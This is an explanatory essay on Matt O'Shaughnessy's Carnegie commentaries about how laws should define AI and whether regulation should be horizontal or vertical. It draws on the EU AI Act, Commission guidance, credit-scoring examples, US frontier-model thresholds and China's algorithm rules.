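# Matt O'Shaughnessy's Carnegie Work on AI Regulation: Definitions, Regulatory Structure and Superintelligence

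## Who Matt O'Shaughnessy is and what he was writing about

Matt O'Shaughnessy is a machine-learning researcher who moved into AI policy after finishing a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech in 2021. In July 2022 he became a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and over the next fourteen months he wrote a few pieces there on how governments should regulate AI.

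Three of those pieces contain most of his thinking on the subject. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022) is about how a law should define AI. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), which he wrote with Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie colleague who specialises in China's AI industry, discusses whether a government does better with one broad AI law or many narrow ones. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) is about what happens to policy when leaders come to believe they will soon see superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities across virtually all domains.

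All three are short commentaries for general policy readers, with arguments based on examples rather than data or a formal method. O'Shaughnessy's February 2023 CV lists the two he had published by then under "Editorials / Commentary", separate from his journal and conference papers. He did his slower work in those research papers, and some of the assumptions in the commentaries come from them.

### From engineering to policy

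The thesis, *Structure and Causality in Understanding Complex Systems* (2021), has four parts. Two are mathematical tools for scientists, one for collecting data efficiently from systems that change over time and one for working out which parts of a system influence which others. The third is a way to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems whose workings nobody can read directly. The fourth, unusual for an electrical engineering dissertation, surveys what the public and AI practitioners think about governing AI.

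O'Shaughnessy was already interested in policy. From 2019 to 2020 he held a fellowship in the Sam Nunn Security Program, part of Georgia Tech's school of international affairs. In 2020 he joined the AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the American arm of a large engineers' association, and in 2022 he became its vice chair. At Carnegie, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile, he studied how AI and other new technologies affect democracy, inequality and human rights. A fourth commentary, *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (2023), is part of that work.

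He has since left Carnegie. An undated profile by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists him as an AI policy fellow in the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. It also lists him as a member of OECD expert groups on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on data and privacy.

### Three kinds of algorithm

Much of the argument over AI rules turns on what sort of program a rule should cover, so a few terms need pinning down.

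Machine learning is a family of techniques that let a computer infer patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. For example, nobody can easily write a pixel-by-pixel rule that separates every handwritten 3 from every handwritten 8, but a programmer can give a program thousands of labelled images and let it adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

A classical algorithm is older and simpler, such as a fixed formula or a standard statistical model. One Idaho county used a questionnaire of eight equally weighted questions to help judges decide whether to hold an accused person in jail before trial. Anyone could work out the score by hand. When state legislators debated such tools in 2019, some could not see how eight questions that never mentioned race could be racially biased. A question about past arrests, which such a questionnaire might plausibly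 include, would carry over any bias in whom the police had arrested.

At the other end are large neural networks. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple calculations, and the adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters. The program that tells 3s from 8s can be a small neural network. O'Shaughnessy's extreme example in 2022 was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues a piece of text with likely next words. It has billions of parameters and cost millions of dollars in computation to train. Such systems are commonly called "black boxes" because engineers can print out every parameter and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

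O'Shaughnessy had tried to do something about that. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, proposed a method for explaining a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) from the outside. They train a second model to draw images like the ones the classifier sees, using a small set of dials. Some dials, which they label α, should change the classifier's answer as much as possible. The others, β, account for everything else about the image. Training looks for the drawing model that maximises

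*I(α; Y) + λ · D*

Here *I(α; Y)* is mutual information, which measures how much the settings of the α dials reveal about the classifier's output *Y*. *D* measures how closely the drawn images resemble real ones, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. Mutual information usually captures only correlation, but here it counts as causal influence because the method assumes the dials are independent of one another.

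The second term keeps the explanations sensible. Without it, in the paper's example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that he would have received the loan if he had made a negative number of late payments.

For a classifier that distinguished 3s from 8s, the researchers used one α dial and seven β dials. Turning the α dial changed the strokes that distinguish the two digits, and the classifier's output changed too. Turning the β dials changed features such as slant and thickness without changing the output. A second test used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. Setting an α dial at random reduced accuracy significantly, while setting a β dial at random made almost no difference.

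These are small, well-defined problems, very different from those a bank or court faces, and the researchers acknowledged this. They wrote that explanation methods risk giving people a "deceptively incomplete understanding" of systems in sensitive uses, or false assurance that a system is fair. They thought this criticism might apply especially to their own method, since it explains one neural network with another.

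### What a regulator can do with an explanation

That worry became the subject of a later paper, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). O'Shaughnessy had helped build an explanation tool, and now he asked who in government could use one. He cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. Officials were clearly enthusiastic, but it was much less clear what they meant by these words.

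He used policy records, earlier research and interviews to examine five cases: the American law on credit discrimination, the Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance to banks on managing their models, a Colorado law on insurers' use of data, a September 2022 European proposal on liability for harm from AI, and an Idaho law that opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection.

Credit decisions best show what happens when the law requires an explanation of a complicated model's output. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex or marital status, among other grounds. It also requires a lender that turns someone down to give "specific reasons". Under the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. According to the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely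 to help the applicant. The rules also include a way to choose the reasons, which is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant.

Suppose a lender awards points for length of employment and for having made few recent credit applications, and an applicant falls 5 points below average on the first and 30 below on the second. The lender reports the recent applications first. Ranking the factors this way takes a minute with a scorecard, which is a classical algorithm. In a large neural network, the factors interact, and there may be no separate score for each one to compare with an average.

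The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, changed its view of how much this mattered. Under the first Trump administration, it stressed the flexibility of Regulation B and shielded one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. Under the Biden administration, it was stricter. In May 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse a missing explanation by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that explanations drawn from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough.

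The phrase applies most directly to methods that build a simple imitation of a complex model and then explain the imitation. The 2020 method works differently, but it also describes a classifier through a second model learned from data, and a lender relying on it would probably have to answer the same question about accuracy.

O'Shaughnessy found disagreement over whether the notices do any good. An officer at one lender said the notices force developers to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world which variables they rely on. Other analysts replied that the notices rarely tell consumers anything they can act on. O'Shaughnessy thought the rules had shaped the industry either way, by making lenders cautious and perhaps steering them towards models that are easier to interpret.

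From the five cases, he concluded that the explanation techniques researchers build are often too complex for understaffed regulators to evaluate and too uncertain to support a yes-or-no legal test. They also tend to explain only a small part of a large system. Plain disclosure, as in Idaho, is far easier to legislate, but it leaves scrutiny to outsiders, and the Idaho civil society groups he consulted had no active effort devoted to pretrial algorithms.

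Five cases, which he picked for variety, cannot show how common these problems are, but they do make it hard to believe that a legislature can settle the matter by writing "explainable" into a statute. One of his remedies was a set of technical standards from which a regulator without deep expertise could choose the requirements that suited its purpose. The first two Carnegie commentaries take the same approach, with general aims in the law and the detail elsewhere.

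The survey from his thesis, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), examined public attitudes to AI. In April and May 2021, the researchers asked 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course whether AI should be "carefully managed" and, separately, whether the government should regulate it. Both groups strongly favoured careful management and backed government regulation less firmly. People who expected to benefit from AI were much keener on its use, but that expectation was much less closely related to whether they wanted it governed.

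### The debate between 2021 and 2023

The three Carnegie commentaries came out during an unusually busy period in AI policy. The European Union was still negotiating the draft of its AI Act, a general law on AI, and China had begun to issue binding rules for particular kinds of algorithm. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, a conversational system whose launch "caught the world off-guard", as Anderljung and Korinek wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024).

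| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| Early 2022 to early 2023 | China rolls out its first two algorithm rules, on recommendation systems and on "deep synthesis" (software that generates content, including deepfakes) |
| 6 October 2022 | O'Shaughnessy on defining AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 14 February 2023 | O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan on the EU's and China's approaches |
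| Mid-2023 | Superintelligence and the possible extinction of humanity become subjects of high-level political debate |
| 14 September 2023 | O'Shaughnessy on superintelligence and policy |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

The mood changed abruptly in 2023. By September, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of the threat from "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and President Joe Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council, and Britain was preparing a global summit on AI safety. O'Shaughnessy wrote his third commentary in response to this.

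The first came out the month before ChatGPT. In it, he used AI-made artwork and deepfakes to show how quickly machine learning was outpacing the wording of official definitions.

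## How a law should define AI

In 2017, after pressure from civil society groups, the New York City Council created a task force to examine the city's growing use of AI. Its subject was "automated decision systems", but its members could not agree on what those were. At one hearing, a city agency complained that the definition was so broad that it might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force was only trying to define which systems needed oversight.

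O'Shaughnessy begins his October 2022 commentary with this episode because he thinks policymakers around the world face the same difficulty. Part of the difficulty is that officials say "AI" where researchers say "machine learning", and "AI" brings to mind superhuman machines rather than "narrow and fallible algorithms". Companies also sell products as AI that their own engineers would call "classic statistical methods". He concludes that no single definition can serve every law, and that drafters have to choose a vocabulary and scope that suit each law's purpose.

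### Two trade-offs

A legal definition of AI can compare machines with people or describe what the machines do. A US Department of Defense strategy uses a human-based definition: "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The OECD's 2019 definition is capability-based and covers a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people.

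Human-based definitions are vague, but they stay usable for a long time. AI researchers have kept a loose definition of their field for decades while their favourite methods changed completely, and its looseness helped them attract money for a wide range of problems. O'Shaughnessy also thinks such definitions leave more room to consider the setting in which people use a system. Capability-based definitions give companies and courts a more definite standard, but they become outdated quickly unless they address a very specific problem.

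O'Shaughnessy's example is image generators. The OECD's definition arguably left them out, along with deepfakes, because it listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions. The EU's draft AI Act, which borrowed from the OECD text, added "content" to the list.

In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2020 American law that copied the OECD's list, which did not then include "content". They argue that the law can still apply to generative AI, since generating something depends on predicting it, but they accept that readers could take the omission to mean the law excludes it. The OECD added "content" in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

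Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents for *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019). They found that AI researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while policymakers used comparisons with human thinking and behaviour. The technical definitions covered more of the technology already in use, and the human-based ones best fitted hypothetical future machines. This complicates O'Shaughnessy's advice, because he recommends human-based wording for broad statutes but also fears that officials will picture science fiction and overlook ordinary software. A year later he warned that the word "intelligence" itself misleads people.

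Lawmakers must decide whether a definition of AI should cover only complex modern systems or classical algorithms too. There are good reasons to cover only the complex systems. They can fail unexpectedly in conditions missing from their training data, as when a self-driving car skids to a halt at an object it does not recognise. Many are also black boxes. Leaving out simple calculations makes a law easier to enforce and obey, and would have avoided New York's argument about spreadsheets.

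O'Shaughnessy replies that simple methods can do the same harm. When secondary school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, UK regulators introduced an algorithm that used decades-old statistical methods to calculate grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Students and parents objected that it was opaque and unreliable, and senior civil servants eventually resigned. The algorithm had the bias problems that people associate with deep learning, because it too reproduced past unfairness.

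A law limited to deep learning would not have covered this case, which shows that a program's complexity is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The case does not prove that an AI law was the right tool, since a rule about exams or discrimination might have been enough.

### Three remedies

O'Shaughnessy's simplest suggestion is to leave AI undefined where precision is not essential. A document can focus on AI's effects, as a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics does. Liability law can target the harm directly. In common-law countries, judges can develop the meaning of a loose term case by case, and legislators can help by stating the law's purpose.

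Many governments already leave AI undefined. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel collected one hundred policies from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and found that thirty-two did not define AI. Most of his examples are declarations and strategies, where the exact boundary matters little, but some are binding laws. He notes that vagueness gives regulators flexibility and may also suit entrepreneurs who hope to exploit it.

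Where a law does need precision, O'Shaughnessy would have the legislature write a broad, human-based definition that covers both classical and complex systems. Agencies would then consult the affected companies, write precise, capability-based definitions for particular problems, and update them as the technology changes. He saw the draft AI Act, with its risk tiers, as a step in this direction, provided that officials could easily update the list of applications in each tier.

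Leaving the definition of AI to agencies became harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A statute that merely leaves "AI" vague is now a weaker basis for agency rules than it was when O'Shaughnessy wrote. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Adams and colleagues go too far when they conclude that Congress can no longer pass that job to agencies.

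Finally, he recommends that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target a harm that only certain complex algorithms cause. He thinks the harm done by simple algorithms is easy to miss because their mathematics makes them look objective.

### What Europe decided

The definition of AI in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act came with a list of techniques that included statistical and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. Critics said this would cover a lot of conventional software. A compromise draft dropped the list but named logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a kind of machine learning, and the final text names no techniques.

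Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to the OECD's 2019 work. The OECD later revised its definition with the EU negotiations in mind, and the EU's final text moved towards that revision.

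Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions, so a great deal depends on the word "infers". The European Commission tried to explain it in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts. Some exclusions are easy to follow, such as standard spreadsheet software without AI features and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

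Regression is where the guidelines become confusing. Linear and logistic regression fit a simple formula to past data, and lenders have long used the logistic kind to estimate whether a borrower will default:

*P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))*

Here *x* is the applicant's details expressed as numbers, *w* is the weight given to each one, and *b* is a constant. A person chooses the formula, and the data determine *w* and *b*. The Commission mentions both kinds of regression in a paragraph on systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. It excludes those systems from the definition because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing".

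The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, criticised the Commission's guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025). It read the exclusion as applying only to optimisation, so that logistic regression would still count as AI when, for example, an authority used it to decide who receives public benefits. It also pointed out that the guidelines contradict the Act's own explanatory text, under which the ability to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. It called it "bizarre" to treat long-established use as a sign that a system is too basic to count, as one of the Commission's tests does. The version of the guidelines dated July 2025 still contains the passages the group criticised.

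Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grades systems by how much of their logic comes from data. At Level 0, people write the whole rule. At Level 1, people set the formula and its numbers come from data, as in the equation above. At Level 2, data also determine which options are used from a list people wrote, such as which facts about a borrower to include. At Level 3, the structure itself comes from data, as with the branches of a decision tree. At Level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the input, as neural networks do. Poretschkin concludes that Level 0 is outside the Act, Levels 3 and 4 are inside, and Levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

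Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression as the final step. For one scorecard, a decision tree divided facts such as monthly income into ranges before points were assigned, and an automatic procedure picked which facts to include. For the other, people did both by hand, using statistical tables. The automated scorecard came out at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1.

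The automated and manual scorecards performed almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard would rank the defaulter as riskier about 85.2 per cent of the time, and the manual one 85.0 per cent. They also scored some facts almost identically. A borrower with one payment between 30 and 59 days late lost 13 points on one scorecard and 14 on the other.

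Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If Level 1 is outside the definition, a lender could escape the high-risk rules by having staff redraw the dividing lines by hand, with hardly any loss of accuracy and no change that the applicant would notice. The result comes from one small dataset, but it is better evidence for O'Shaughnessy's broad default than anything in his own commentary.

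### Five systems under four definitions

The OECD's 2019 wording has its own difficulty with credit scores. An accompanying OECD paper described an AI system as having sensors, a logic and "actuators", the parts that act on the world. Sun and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, scoring software has no actuator, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. But the OECD paper also allows people to serve as actuators, which would bring the software under the definition.

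The table applies each definition to five systems. A dagger (†) marks verdicts reached by applying the definition's wording directly, and a court might reject these verdicts. The others come from the sources named.

| System | Human-based (US defence strategy) | OECD, 2019 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Commission guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Doubtful: such sums once took a clerk † | Possibly, if it makes a forecast † | No: a person wrote the rule † | No (European Commission) |
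| 2020 exam algorithm | Yes: grading normally takes a teacher's judgement † | Yes: it decides grades † | Unclear: depends how much of the method came from data † | Unclear: might count as a basic statistical rule † |
| Logistic-regression credit score | Yes: loan officers used to judge this † | Yes on the short wording †; a strict reading of the longer paper could exclude it (Sun and colleagues) | Yes if data built its structure, otherwise unclear (Poretschkin) | Possibly not, if data only set the weights (Poretschkin); yes (ICCL) |
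| Image generator | Yes: illustration normally takes a person † | Arguably no (O'Shaughnessy); arguably yes, on the matching US wording (Adams and colleagues) | Yes: it produces "content" † | Yes (European Commission) |
| Large language model | Yes: writing normally takes a person † | Arguably no (O'Shaughnessy); arguably yes, on the matching US wording (Adams and colleagues) | Yes (Poretschkin) | Yes (European Commission) |

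The human-based definition clearly covers the exam algorithm because it depends on the task rather than the method. The European wording is much better at excluding spreadsheets, but it is unclear whether it covers the exam algorithm and the credit score, which are the kind of classical algorithms that worried O'Shaughnessy.

A broad reading of Article 3(1) would also place little burden on most companies. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A shop that uses regression to forecast sales could fall within the definition and still have no duties under the Act.

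### Should a law define AI at all?

Legal definitions that compare AI with humans have a weakness, which is that people don't agree on what human intelligence is. Thirty-six of the policies in Weitzel's survey make such a comparison. Weitzel argues that these definitions cover weak programs that seem human and miss powerful ones that don't. His example of a weak program is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and gave stock replies. Its script filled a page and a half, yet it persuaded many people that it was intelligent.

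The boundary of AI also moves over time. If a law defines AI as a system that does what "normally" requires human intelligence, a company could argue that its product stopped being AI once machines did the job routinely. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". But Schuett thinks this mainly describes everyday speech, since some written definitions have lasted for decades. Careful drafting would help too. An older formula covers tasks that would require intelligence *if a person did them*. Tasks still meet that test when machines do them routinely, but the test is so broad that it also includes long division.

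O'Shaughnessy accepts that human-based wording is imprecise and relies on agencies to clarify it. Europe's experience suggests they may not succeed. The European Commission consulted widely and wrote twelve pages of guidance, but lenders still cannot tell whether their credit scorecards count as AI.

Capability-based wording can also invite comparisons with people. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that "infers" suggests thinking to most readers. She adds that the OECD's revised definition, which uses the same word, leaves out rule-based programs such as ELIZA but covers traditional weather forecasting.

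Schuett would drop the term "AI". He says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible. He thinks existing definitions of AI are flexible but imprecise, and that they cover both too much and too little. He considers it debatable whether they are understandable and practical. He proposes that lawmakers decide which risks they want to reduce and then name what causes them, which might be a technique such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving physical objects.

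O'Shaughnessy's view is closer to Schuett's than it first appears. He also favours laws that target harms directly, and he likes the AI Act's lists of applications, but he would keep a broad, overarching definition of AI as well. Although Schuett's approach is more exact, it depends on lawmakers foreseeing the risk. It would have covered exam grading in 2020 only if somebody had already thought to include it.

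A law can also avoid the term "AI". The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, covers "automated decision systems" used for important decisions, whatever the technology. Adams and colleagues note that this wording needed no update after ChatGPT. But New York's task force could not agree on what the same term covered, so avoiding the word "AI" does not settle which systems a law should cover.

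### Counting computation and revenue

Since O'Shaughnessy wrote, legislators have found a more exact way to define which AI systems a law covers, at least for the largest ones, by using numerical thresholds. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to Adams and colleagues, the EU uses tools such as thresholds for training computation to regulate particular large companies.

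California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would take a machine doing a million billion calculations a second more than 3,000 years. The total includes later rounds of training, which earlier thresholds usually left out. The law then uses annual revenue to separate large frontier developers from others.

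New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the term "frontier model". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Numerical thresholds like these fit Schuett's criteria of precision and practicality well. A company knows its revenue and can add up its computation, and no court has to decide what intelligence is. But computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Adams and colleagues warn that SB 53 may miss small models trained to imitate large ones (called "distilled" models) and groups of small models that are more capable together. It is also unclear whether the threshold counts the computation a model uses while answering questions, which has become a substantial part of the total. A revenue test protects start-ups, but it could also exempt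 a small company with a dangerous model. California requires an annual review of the definitions, which is the sort of updating O'Shaughnessy wanted.

He had allowed for such narrow laws, as long as they target harms that only certain complex systems cause. SB 53 fits that exception reasonably well, since its sponsor was worried about catastrophic risks such as AI help with chemical or biological weapons and wanted to regulate only "a small number of well-resourced companies". But it would be a problem if legislators treated such a law as their whole answer to AI, because it would miss the exam algorithm and both of Poretschkin's scorecards, which would use far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

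## One broad law or many narrow ones: the EU and China compared

In February 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compared two approaches to regulating AI. Horizontal regulation uses one comprehensive law to cover the many uses and effects of AI. Vertical regulation uses separate rules for each application or type of AI. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, was mostly horizontal, while China's algorithm rules were mostly vertical.

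O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan called the EU and Chinese regimes experiments and hoped other countries would learn from the results. Almost four years later, there are some results. The differences are easiest to see by following one product through each system.

### A hiring tool in Europe

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk systems have to meet requirements before and after they go on sale, limited-risk ones such as chatbots face only transparency rules, and most other uses face only voluntary measures. Suppose a recruitment agency buys software that searches job boards, social media and its own CVs for people who match a recruiter's criteria, then draws up a shortlist. The European Commission gives a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system. According to the Commission's *Employment* guidance, AI in recruitment may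 perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

The tool stays in the same tier even if a recruiter approves its shortlist. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that human involvement matters only as evidence that the software does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. A developer that claims this exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simpler version, according to Cooley, another law firm.

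As a high-risk system, the tool has to meet "essential requirements" for risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, among other things. These requirements are general, and technical standards supply the detail. The Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard, and their joint committee on AI drafts it. The Commission reviews the draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan expected most to take this easier route.

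The first such standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning a developer's internal procedures and records for building and maintaining AI. It mainly supports one article of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". It is an early part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

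Nobody outside the company has to approve the hiring tool before it goes on sale. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk uses that involve outside assessors. Once the tool is on sale, a national authority supervises it. But if the same corporate group made both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, usually supervises it instead. Two agencies could therefore buy nearly identical tools that have different supervisors.

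The tool's developer has none of these high-risk duties yet, because the amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A product already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Software changes often, so this exemption may not protect many products for long, but it gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

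### A news feed in China

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces China's first binding rules on algorithms to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, a technology company whose algorithms chose what each reader saw. The Party thought the algorithms threatened its control over public discussion. The regulation on recommendation algorithms followed at the end of 2021.

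Under this regulation, a company that runs a news feed must "actively transmit positive energy". Its staff must manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. It may not design the feed to make users addicted. Users gain the right to switch off recommendations, delete the tags that personalise them, and receive an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. It also protects delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, because journalists and academics had documented the dangers of their work while officials were drafting the regulation.

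The company also has to file with the algorithm registry, which covers algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It reports how it trained and uses the algorithm, which datasets it trained it on, and what the security risks are. The public can see a shorter version of the filing. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so some companies have had to make more than five for a single app.

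After that, much depends on the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies can't tell from the text how much positive energy is enough. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought some of the requirements were so vague that regulators could use them to force almost any change. A vertical rule can therefore define quite precisely which algorithms it covers while leaving it unclear what they must do.

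### What each approach needs

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan concluded that neither approach works alone. One law cannot give meaningfully specific instructions for every use of AI, so it has to leave the detail to standards bodies, specialist regulators or courts. Unconnected narrow rules create a "compliance mess", so the regulators who write them need shared tools such as the registry.

They also thought that the right mix depends on the government. A horizontal law needs a legislature that can amend it as the technology changes. The bodies that fill in the detail have to resist industry capture, since weak standards would weaken the law. Vertical rules need agencies that coordinate, or each will reinvent the same tools. The agencies also need enough money and technical skill to stand up to the companies they regulate.

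These conditions are sensible, but they don't divide neatly, because industry capture is a risk for vertical regulation too. China's narrow rules also leave much of their detail to technical standards, which companies help to shape. When officials drafted the 2022 rules on deepfakes, they adopted the term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had popularised as a politically safer name.

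### Europe's late standards

The EU's legislators have shown that they can change the law. The 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by its use, which is awkward for a general-purpose model that can both shortlist job candidates and write software. Legislators added rules for such models during the negotiations, and these have applied since August 2025.

The EU amended the finished Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. One part responded to new technology by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. But the main effect was to delay the high-risk duties. Those for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated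 products such as toys and medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and to member states being slow to set up national authorities. CEN and CENELEC had formed their AI committee in June 2021, so more than five years passed before one of its standards took effect under the Act. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. That October the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this "exceptional and temporary". If the vote was skipped, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version of the standard.

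O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had expected the details to take years to settle. Their concern about standards was industry influence, and the evidence on that is mixed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 members of the committee for its 2025 report *Setting the rules of their own game* and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. Replying to a later complaint from the group, the European Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

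The two counts may differ simply because they classify people differently, since a consultant could call himself independent. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the committee's membership list leaves out employers. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more open.

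Counting members is a poor way to detect capture, because a committee full of company engineers could still write a strict standard. The Commission's review is slightly better evidence. The Commission refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management requirement, because it used a different concept of "risk" and had a different overall purpose. Companies already using the standard would presumably have preferred that it be accepted. This suggests that the Commission is willing to reject a convenient standard, at least when the mismatch is plain.

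The other doubt in 2023 was whether the AI Office could make up for weak national regulators. The amendment gave the office exclusive supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and gave the Commission similar powers over AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The text also says the Commission "should" provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but funding for them depends on the ordinary budget process.

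The amendment also made the Act a little less horizontal. Machinery makers had faced overlapping duties under the Act and the EU's machinery law, so the amendment moved them to "a sectoral approach". The Commission now has until August 2028 to write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. This is close to the mixture O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan recommended, in which a specialist law applies common requirements.

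Hiring may need something similar. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who analysed the Act's treatment of workplaces, argues that a product-safety framework does not properly address the unequal power of employers and workers, and calls for additional sector-specific rules.

### China's quick revisions

China finished its deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The rules technically covered most generative AI, but officials had written them with deepfakes in mind and soon decided they were inadequate. China released a draft of new rules for generative AI in April 2023.

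The draft required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. O'Shaughnessy pointed out in May 2023 that regulators would have to either enforce such terms literally, which would all but prohibit the technology, or enforce them loosely and let through content they wanted to stop. The final version, released that summer, was much less restrictive.

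The resulting system was still strict. Developers must register and test their models before releasing them to the public, as Sheehan (2026) describes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. The tests involve thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

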